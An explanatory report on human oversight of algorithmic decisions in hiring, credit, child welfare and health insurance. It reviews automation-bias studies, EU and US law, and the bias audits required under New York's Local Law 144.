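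De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) review research on automation bias in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and report that time pressure and complicated tasks make the bias worse, while having to account to others for one's decisions reduces it. This gives some support to the argument for human control, because it suggests that accountable people check more carefully, but the support is weaker if they also have to work fast.

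People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, often after seeing the software get something wrong. This is called algorithm aversion, and Gaudeul and colleagues think it describes the recruiters and bankers they studied better than automation bias does.

Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's own prejudice and rejecting advice that doesn't. It is a particular problem for human review because the reviewer's corrections may also be biased. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In one with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone when it matched a stereotype about that person's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The effect did not appear among 1,345 civil servants, perhaps because a recent scandal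 over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made them more alert to such bias.

The evidence for selective adherence in the Joint Research Centre's experiment is mixed. The generic AI shifted men's choices towards men more than it shifted women's choices, as selective adherence would predict. But the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as strongly without AI as with it. The AI's bias seems to have added to their own without making them act on their own more strongly.

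A real-world example comes from Kentucky, which in 2011 began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. The economist Alex Albright found that the racial gap in those decisions then grew. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to two patterns. Judges in counties with more White residents followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. The second pattern would make decisions unfair even if the score were perfectly fair.

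In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for White defendants.

Medical expertise does not reliably protect clinicians from biased AI advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own they were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, but deliberately biased models lowered it by about 11. One of these tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

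Some of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which was an X-ray highlighting the areas that had influenced the model. For the biased models, these areas could be irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Clinicians who saw the explanations still lost about 9 points of accuracy with the biased models, and the small improvement over those who saw no explanation could easily have been chance.

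### Child-welfare workers who overrode the score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced software to help its hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The software gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. The county later discovered that a fault had caused the software to display wrong scores for some reports. The fault let researchers study how workers had responded to wrong scores, which would have been unethical to show them deliberately.

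De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where the score was too low, and in about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings supported these choices, leading to an open case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

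Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. The software marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They still investigated only 57% of the reports it had marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked reports. At lower scores, they were not noticeably good at spotting exaggerated risk.

This is good evidence that people can correct errors, but bias is harder to correct. When the software miscounted a family's earlier contacts with the agency, a worker could look up the correct number. But a worker can't find a bias that shows only in totals across many cases by checking one family's records.

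Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the racial gap in child welfare workers' decisions with the gap the software would have produced alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison after the county supplied better data. Investigating every child the software rated high-risk would have covered 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of White children. Workers who used the software investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, so the gap was 7.1 percentage points instead of 17.9.

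The difference arises partly because the rule would have led to many more investigations. But even a rule limited to children marked for mandatory investigation, about a quarter of the total, would have left a gap of 11.7 points. The gap was 7.8 points before the software arrived, so the workers mainly kept it from growing.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since the families' circumstances may have differed. The software alone was more accurate than the workers in the original data but slightly less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from these data which was better.

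### What the child-welfare workers had

Independent information was probably the most important advantage Allegheny's workers had. They knew what the caller had said and could look through the county's records themselves. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment saw the same six characteristics as the generic AI, so they could disagree with how it weighed them but had no other facts with which to challenge its advice.

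The workers had also made these decisions before the software existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who have always worked with a score will do as well. If they don't, human review could become less effective as experienced staff retire, even if the review rules stay the same.

Distrust may have helped too. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the county's workers got very little information about how the software worked and considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly. They played a kind of guessing game to learn more about it. People who have seen a tool go wrong have a reason to check it, although too much distrust would make them ignore good advice.

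None of these advantages is enough by itself. The biased model still misled the clinicians in Jabbour's study, although they had the patient's details and the training to interpret them. Kentucky's judges had experience, information and the authority to disagree, but they used that authority unevenly. Being able to override a system helps only if the reviewer's own judgment is less biased than the advice.

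*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people and software can do better together. Its randomised trial covered 4,681 children at another US child protection agency, where teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score based on past child-welfare records. They looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to disregard it.

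Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, although this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A broader measure of harm also improved. Investigations did not rise overall, and the teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that they spent more time discussing who had custody, the other children in the family and recent changes. The score summarised the family's history, so the teams could focus on the new report.

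Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, but with it, the rates were similar. The software seems to have corrected a human bias here, whereas in Allegheny the workers had limited the software's bias. This result is encouraging, but only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of the change could be largely due to chance. Grimon and Mills also estimate from simulations that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. They could not test this directly because letting the software decide by itself was not legally or practically possible.

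The recruiter with 400 applications is in a much weaker position than these teams. She works alone, has a few minutes at most for each file, and knows only what the applicant wrote, which the ranking tool has already processed. If she phoned the accountant ranked 212th, she might learn something that wasn't in the application, but she can't call all 400 applicants.

### How many cases would reveal a bias?

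Suppose a tool approves 50% of the applicants in one group and 40% of equally qualified applicants in another. That difference is large, but a reviewer who has seen 20 applicants from each group has little chance of recognising it.

The reason is random variation. On average she will see ten approvals in the first group and eight in the second, but the numbers will vary a lot from one set of 40 applicants to the next. The standard error measures how much the observed gap typically varies:

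√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.16, or about 16 percentage points

The typical variation is therefore larger than the gap. In roughly three out of ten such samples, the disadvantaged group will do at least as well as the other group. The reviewer could also see a bias that isn't there. If the tool approved 45% of both groups, a gap of at least 10 points in either direction would still appear in about six out of ten samples.

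A statistician would want enough cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time. The number needed in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.10² ≈ 385

In this formula, 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 20 cases per group, the chance of detection is only about 10%.

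Smaller biases take far more cases to detect. Detecting a gap between rates of 50% and 45% takes about 1,560 applicants per group. Kline and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 percentage points among large US employers, and detecting one that small at similar callback rates would take roughly 6,500 applicants per group.

A reviewer who handles 40 applications a week, half from each group, would need more than four months to see 385 from each. She would also have to record every applicant's group and result, since nobody can reliably track 770 decisions from memory, and check that the groups were equally qualified. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would spare her the counting. But if several reviewers share the work, each sees only some of the cases,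 and the developer may update the tool before any of them has seen enough to detect a pattern.

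## What does the law require of human oversight, and when is it real?

Most laws on the subject require that a person be able to overrule an AI system, and only a few require that a person make the decision. Either kind of oversight is real only if the reviewer has the power to change the outcome and the facts, time and skill to know when to change it. A recruiter who approves 380 rejections in an afternoon may have the power to reverse them but not the time or information to judge which ones are wrong.

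Europe's main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. The US rules below come from individual states.

| Rule | Main requirement | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions | Yes |
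| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained overseers who can override a high-risk system | No. It starts on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| California privacy regulations | Notice, and usually an opt-out, when technology replaces human decision-making | Not yet. Companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply with this part |
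| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician decides whether care is medically necessary | Yes |
| Texas SB 815 | Health insurers may not use AI to decide, even partly, against coverage | Yes |
| Illinois therapy law | AI may not provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions | Yes |

Under the GDPR and California's privacy regulations, the restrictions on automated decisions do not apply if a person is sufficiently involved, so companies have a reason to involve someone as cheaply as they can. The other laws in the table require human involvement.

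### Article 22 and credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusals of online credit applications and recruiting "without any human intervention". A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

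Because of the word "solely", an organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities anticipated this. *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) quotes their guidance that the person involved must have "the authority and competence to change the decision"; otherwise, the oversight is only a token gesture.

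The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA refused to give details, arguing partly that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left with no one to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would say that it had decided nothing and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

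Under the ruling, whether a decision was automated depends on how far the score determined the result, so a bank employee's signature does not settle the question. By the same reasoning, if a company interviews only the 20 applicants whom its tool ranks highest, its rejection of the accountant in 212th place is arguably automated, no matter who issues it. But the court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score before its own judgment counts.

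The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it proposes that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and design its oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

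Article 22 could still change. According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), under a European Commission proposal it would no longer have been a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise text among member states had dropped the idea. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes it as the starting point for talks with the other EU institutions. The existing article applies until those talks produce a law.

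### California's three-part test

California's privacy agency has written a more specific definition. Its regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about jobs, lending, housing, education or health care. A company escapes them only if a person is involved who:

- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision,
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and
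- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The recruiter who approves 380 rejections without opening the files fails the second part. Her employer would therefore have to tell applicants about the tool and generally let them opt out. The employer could avoid offering the opt-out by letting rejected applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

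Appeals let the recruiter spend time on cases where someone has asked for a review, which is a better use of an afternoon than skimming every file. But people appeal only if they suspect a mistake, and the accountant may assume that 211 people were better.

### What the AI Act will require

Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

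Deployers have their own duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

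These rules don't generally require a human in the loop, except for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from such software before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control. For most other uses, a human on the loop is enough. An employer could satisfy Article 14 by letting the tool reject applicants while a trained recruiter monitors it, but Article 22 of the GDPR would be the main legal obstacle.

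The duty on automation bias looks weak. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment were warned that the system might lead them to discriminate, but its bias still affected whom they chose. Neither article mentions time, though a court might decide that "necessary support" includes it.

Corrêa and colleagues also point out that the developer chooses the oversight measures but may know little about where customers will use the system, and that the Act doesn't oblige developers and customers to cooperate before use begins. A developer might build a good override button without knowing that the customer expects one recruiter to handle 400 files. Corrêa and colleagues worry that too much then falls on the individual overseers, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain".

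These duties were due to apply to hiring and credit from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Under the regulation, a system already on the market when the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. An employer that buys a hiring tool in November 2027, before the duties start, may therefore never have to meet them for that tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

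The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to help staff learn about it. The National Law Review still warns companies not to treat the changes as a broad pause in regulation.

### Decisions reserved for a professional

Some US states have gone further than the EU by reserving certain decisions for specific professionals. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances and their own doctor's recommendation.

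Texas followed in 2025 with SB 815. According to Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the law bars insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" and lets the state's insurance department audit how they use it. The word "partly" could make this stricter than California's rule. If an insurer's doctor reads an AI summary that recommends a refusal and then agrees with it, the AI has arguably made part of the determination.

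Both laws concern refusals and leave software free to approve care. This makes sense because a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can leave a patient untreated.

Since August 2025, Illinois has barred anyone from offering therapy through AI. Therapists there may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with their clients, even if they review every word afterwards. They can use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

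The case for the Illinois rule is strongest if being understood by another person is part of what therapy provides. It is weaker for people who cannot find or afford a therapist, because they may instead confide in a general chatbot that isn't sold as therapy, with no professional involved.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Laws that reserve decisions for doctors assume the doctors will consider each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

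Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When they didn't match, the claim went to a doctor, who could sign denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna disputed the account and said the software was simple sorting technology, not AI. Denials could leave patients with the bill, but Cigna said that nobody went without treatment because of the reviews, since they took place after patients had received their care.

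A doctor signed every denial, so a human was literally in the loop. The doctor could presumably have refused to sign, but had no chance to find a reason to. SB 1120 would seem to rule out this kind of review today, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But a regulator would need the insurer's records of how long each review took, because a signature doesn't show that.

Speed alone doesn't prove that a review is empty, of course. A doctor can recognise a duplicate claim in a few seconds.

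### Green's critique and "humanwashing"

In a 2022 article, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that they can make matters worse. They "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", because an agency can answer doubts about a tool by pointing to the person who checks it. They also shift blame for the tool's errors from the agency and the vendor to that person, in effect creating a moral crumple zone.

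Green would reverse the order. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm was appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's justification before the algorithm was adopted.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the criticism to companies. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without disclosing what the human does. They trace the loop to control engineering, where a machine's sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back. They argue that a person who approves a loan decision is not part of such a circuit.

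Wilson and colleagues' complaint about evidence matters more than their complaint about the metaphor. Most people understand the phrase to mean that somebody has to approve the decision, and a better phrase would not give that person more time. Wilson and colleagues more usefully suggest asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has measured it. They cite Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

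If that pattern holds, compulsory review could become more harmful as AI improves. But the pattern is an average, and the randomised trial in child protection suggests that a team with independent information can do better with a score than without one. Green's critique is therefore most convincing against rules that require human review without requiring evidence that it helps.

It is also hard to know how often oversight rules lead agencies to buy bad tools, because some agencies would have bought them without the rules and used them with no human checks.

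### The recruiter's afternoon

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that suit the role. The EDPS adds that organisations should give overseers enough time, train them, and make sure they do not fear consequences for disagreeing. The recruiter with 400 applications can use these conditions to check whether her own oversight is effective.

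She needs to be able to move the accountant from 212th place to an interview before the rejection goes out. If the company has already filled all 20 interview slots, she must also be able to drop someone else or add a slot.

She needs the accountant's full application, an indication of why the tool ranked the accountant low, and preferably facts the tool did not have. With only names and scores, she would have no basis for disagreeing with the tool.

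She most clearly fails the time condition. A four-hour afternoon gives her 38 seconds for each of the 380 rejections. At two minutes each, they would take nearly 13 hours.

She also needs to know what makes a good accountant and where the tool tends to fail. The EDPS recommends showing overseers examples of the system's failures during training, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. She would probably learn more from seeing one or two carers' applications that were wrongly rejected in a previous round than from a lecture on bias.

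Finally, disagreeing with the tool must not make her job harder. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Staff could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A company can create the same pressure without meaning to if it requires the recruiter to write a justification when she overrules the tool but not when she agrees with it.

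The company could let her read 60 files properly, at four minutes each, and leave the other 320 rejections to the tool. This would be better oversight than having her click through all 380. In the EU, however, those 320 decisions would then be openly automated and fall under Article 22, while a company that had her click through every file could claim that a human had decided. The law then favours the worse arrangement unless regulators check whether she actually reviewed the files, as their own guidance says they should.

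### Three layers of oversight

Some of what the law hopes for from the recruiter is not a job for someone reading individual files. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, and divide the work into at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. A radiologist who fixes an error in an AI-written report is doing this.
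- **Systemic oversight** looks at results over days or weeks and changes the system or the way people use it. A developer might notice that a model's accuracy is slipping and retrain it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might use reports from patients to insist on retraining.

In the hiring case, the recruiter would reconsider the accountant's application, an analyst would compare carers' results with other applicants' over many vacancies, and a compliance officer would make the company act if the difference looked unlawful. One person can have more than one role. For example, the recruiter might notice that she keeps reinstating applicants who have had career breaks and tell the analyst.

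The division helps because each layer requires different information. The recruiter would need to see hundreds of cases from each group to recognise even a large bias, and the analyst can look at them all together. But the analyst would probably never learn that a particular accountant had spent four years caring for a parent.

Gaube and colleagues break real-time work down further. An overseer needs the right information, and she has to notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. She also has to be able to intervene, and intervening has to be feasible at that moment. Separating these conditions shows where a review fails. Cigna's doctors could hardly notice anything in 1.2 seconds, whereas Poland's job centre staff may have noticed mistakes that their managers did not want them to correct.

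The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar and is so far more a planning aid than a proven method. Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two official overseers might each leave problems to the other. They tested whether the template was practical, but not whether it reduced harm. The boundary between systemic and compliance oversight is also blurred, since both can lead to someone retraining the model.

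### Remedies

A high rate of agreement does not show whether people are reviewing properly. The EDPS describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was right 95% of the time, the officers may have caught every error, or they may have accepted every error and overruled the system only when it was right. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what the officers did when the system was wrong.

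Planting test cases is one way to find out whether human oversight is real. Airport scanners use threat image projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener straight away whether she caught them. The technique addresses people's tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer of a good AI system faces much the same problem, because errors become rarer as the system improves.

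An employer could give the recruiter a few fictional applications from excellent candidates whom the tool appeared to have ranked near the bottom. If she rejected them all, the employer would know that her review was nominal. The test would cover only the kinds of error the employer thought to plant, and it would work less well if she could recognise the fakes.

Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this along with other designs that make people think before accepting advice. Compared with showing an explanation, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. So deciding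 first makes reviewers more independent, but not necessarily more accurate.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output is also slow. If the recruiter had to assess all 400 applicants before seeing the ranking, the tool would save her almost no time. Deciding first suits a radiologist, who has to look at the scan anyway.

Organisations can also add a second reviewer. The EDPS distinguishes between a colleague who checks the first person's decision and one who judges the case without knowing that decision. Independent judgment keeps the second person from deferring to the first, though it costs more.

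The second reader can be an AI system. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram and discuss any that either of them finds suspicious. In a study published in 2023, Karin Dembrower and colleagues added AI as a third independent reader for about 55,000 women. One radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The radiologists did their first reading without seeing the AI's opinion, and the discussions then focused their attention on the suspicious scans.

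A recruiter could do something similar with a sample, assessing 40 randomly chosen applications without seeing the ranking and then reopening those where her assessment differed most from the tool's. At four minutes each, the 40 assessments would take less than three hours. The EDPS warns that sampling can miss errors in the files nobody picks and often comes too late for the people affected. The company should therefore hold back its rejections until she has finished. Even then, if she and the tool both mark down career breaks, their assessments of the accountant will match and nobody will reopen her file.

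## Can audits find and prevent bias without a human in each decision?

Audits can find bias without a human in each decision, including kinds of bias that nobody reading individual files would notice. Preventing bias is harder, because someone also has to run a proper test and fix any bias it finds. New York City's law requiring employers to audit their hiring tools is the best known of its kind, but so far it has produced few audits, many of them uninformative.

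The case for audits is that bias is a pattern over many decisions. A reviewer who reads one file at a time would need months to notice even a large gap between groups. An auditor can examine every decision the tool has made, or run 100,000 invented applications through it overnight, and repeat the test after each update. On this view, paying a person to approve each decision wastes her time and may do harm, because it suggests that she is guarding against bias she has no way to see.

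### How to test a system

A bias audit tests a system's outputs over many cases for differences between groups. The simplest kind compares outcomes. The auditor collects the system's past decisions, calculates the share of each group it selected, and divides each share by the highest share. The result, called the impact ratio, describes what happened to real applicants but not why.

To look for a cause, the auditor can change only the name or pronouns in thousands of applications and check whether the results differ by clearly more than they do between exact copies. Researchers used this method in most of the tests of language models as recruiters and doctors. It finds only bias that depends on the detail changed, so it would have missed the bias in the health program that used cost as a measure of need.

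The auditor has a better chance of finding that kind of bias by inspecting the data and the code. She checks what the developers trained the tool to predict, whose records they used, and which inputs could stand in for sex or race. She can also train a second model to predict applicants' sex from the same inputs. If its predictions are accurate, deleting the "sex" field has not removed the information.

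In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built an experimental tool for scoring résumés, using ten years of applications that came mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers found this and removed the effect of such words, but they could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. The company eventually dropped the project. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

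After release, the auditor can repeat the outcome comparison every month, but frequent checks produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of flagging a fair tool, a year of monthly checks has about a 46% chance of flagging it at least once. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but real problems then take longer to detect.

### Sixty men and forty-two women

Suppose a tool considers 200 men and 200 women for interviews and selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women:

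- Men: 60 / 200 = 30%
- Women: 42 / 200 = 21%
- Impact ratio: 21% / 30% = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. The tool would have needed to select six more women to reach 0.8. Chance is not a very likely explanation, since a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap this large only about 4% of the time.

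A ratio of 0.70 doesn't prove that the tool discriminated, because more of the men may have had a qualification the job needs. US law generally lets an employer defend a selection method with unequal results by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. An applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally good and less discriminatory method. The ratio is a good reason to compare men and women with the same qualifications, and then to swap the identities on their applications.

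A ratio above 0.8 proves even less, because rejection rates can still differ widely. A tool that selects 90% of men and 75% of women has a ratio of 0.83, but it rejects women two and a half times as often. The ratio is also unstable in small samples. If a tool selects 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more woman raises it to 0.83.

A tool that easily passes an audit by sex could still reject the accountant whom the hiring tool ranked 212th. Suppose it rejects everyone with a career break and selects 5% of everyone else, and that 10% of women and 2% of men have had a break. It then selects 4.5% of women and 4.9% of men, a ratio of 0.92. The audit would raise no concern, even though the tool rejects everyone who took time off to care for a parent.

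### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year for differences by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tools. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

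The law does not require the tool to pass the audit, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Publicity is meant to embarrass employers into choosing fairer tools and let applicants avoid the worst ones.

That works only if employers publish the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for these documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

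This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email or posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. Some may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Employers have so much freedom because of how the city defines a covered tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them if human managers play the main part in the decision. State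 legislators have proposed bills to close this loophole and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

The loophole lets companies use human control to avoid the audit. The company whose recruiter clicks through 380 rejections could say that her judgment counts for more than the ranking, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Applicants would then be rejected without a careful review or a test of the tool.

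Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.70 would help the people suing.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits under the law. They found 116, in 44 reports published by early November 2024, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

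In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In the smaller set of reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. Both results can hold because each audit contains many ratios, so at least one can easily be low, sometimes by chance. Wright and colleagues also suspect that employers with worse results were less likely to publish.

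Readers can learn little about an employer from many of the posted numbers. For tools that score applicants, the law requires audits to report the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose the ranking tool places 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women in the top half, but the company interviews only the top 20, who are 15 men and 5 women. The audit would report a ratio of 1.0, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.33.

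An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Gerchick and colleagues found that several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted audits of HireVue's tools with identical results. Pooling employers can hide problems, just as combining positions did for the vendor pymetrics, whose overall ratio for Black applicants was acceptable even though the ratios for some positions were much lower.

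If there are too few real decisions to analyse, the auditor can use test data, as happened in about 16% of the reports. In some of these, the auditor had given invented applicants random scores, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats anyone.

Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 54 of 300 women, and the ratio falls to 0.60. If all 100 were women and the tool selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.71.

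Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided between groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure was 28%, which is still high enough to make a pass hard to trust.

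The law lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which has often meant Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants. There is a statistical case for this, since a ratio based on 15 people is mostly noise. Pooling data from many employers would give a better estimate for these groups but would hide which employer was responsible for any gap. A swap test avoids this trade-off because the auditor can invent as many applicants from a small group as she needs.

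### Enforcement and the position in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

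The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. When the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits, they found at least 17 potential problems. This comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But under a law like this one, there would be little evidence whether employers complied or not. The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better training and closer review of audits. It declined to search for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate why it received so few complaints.

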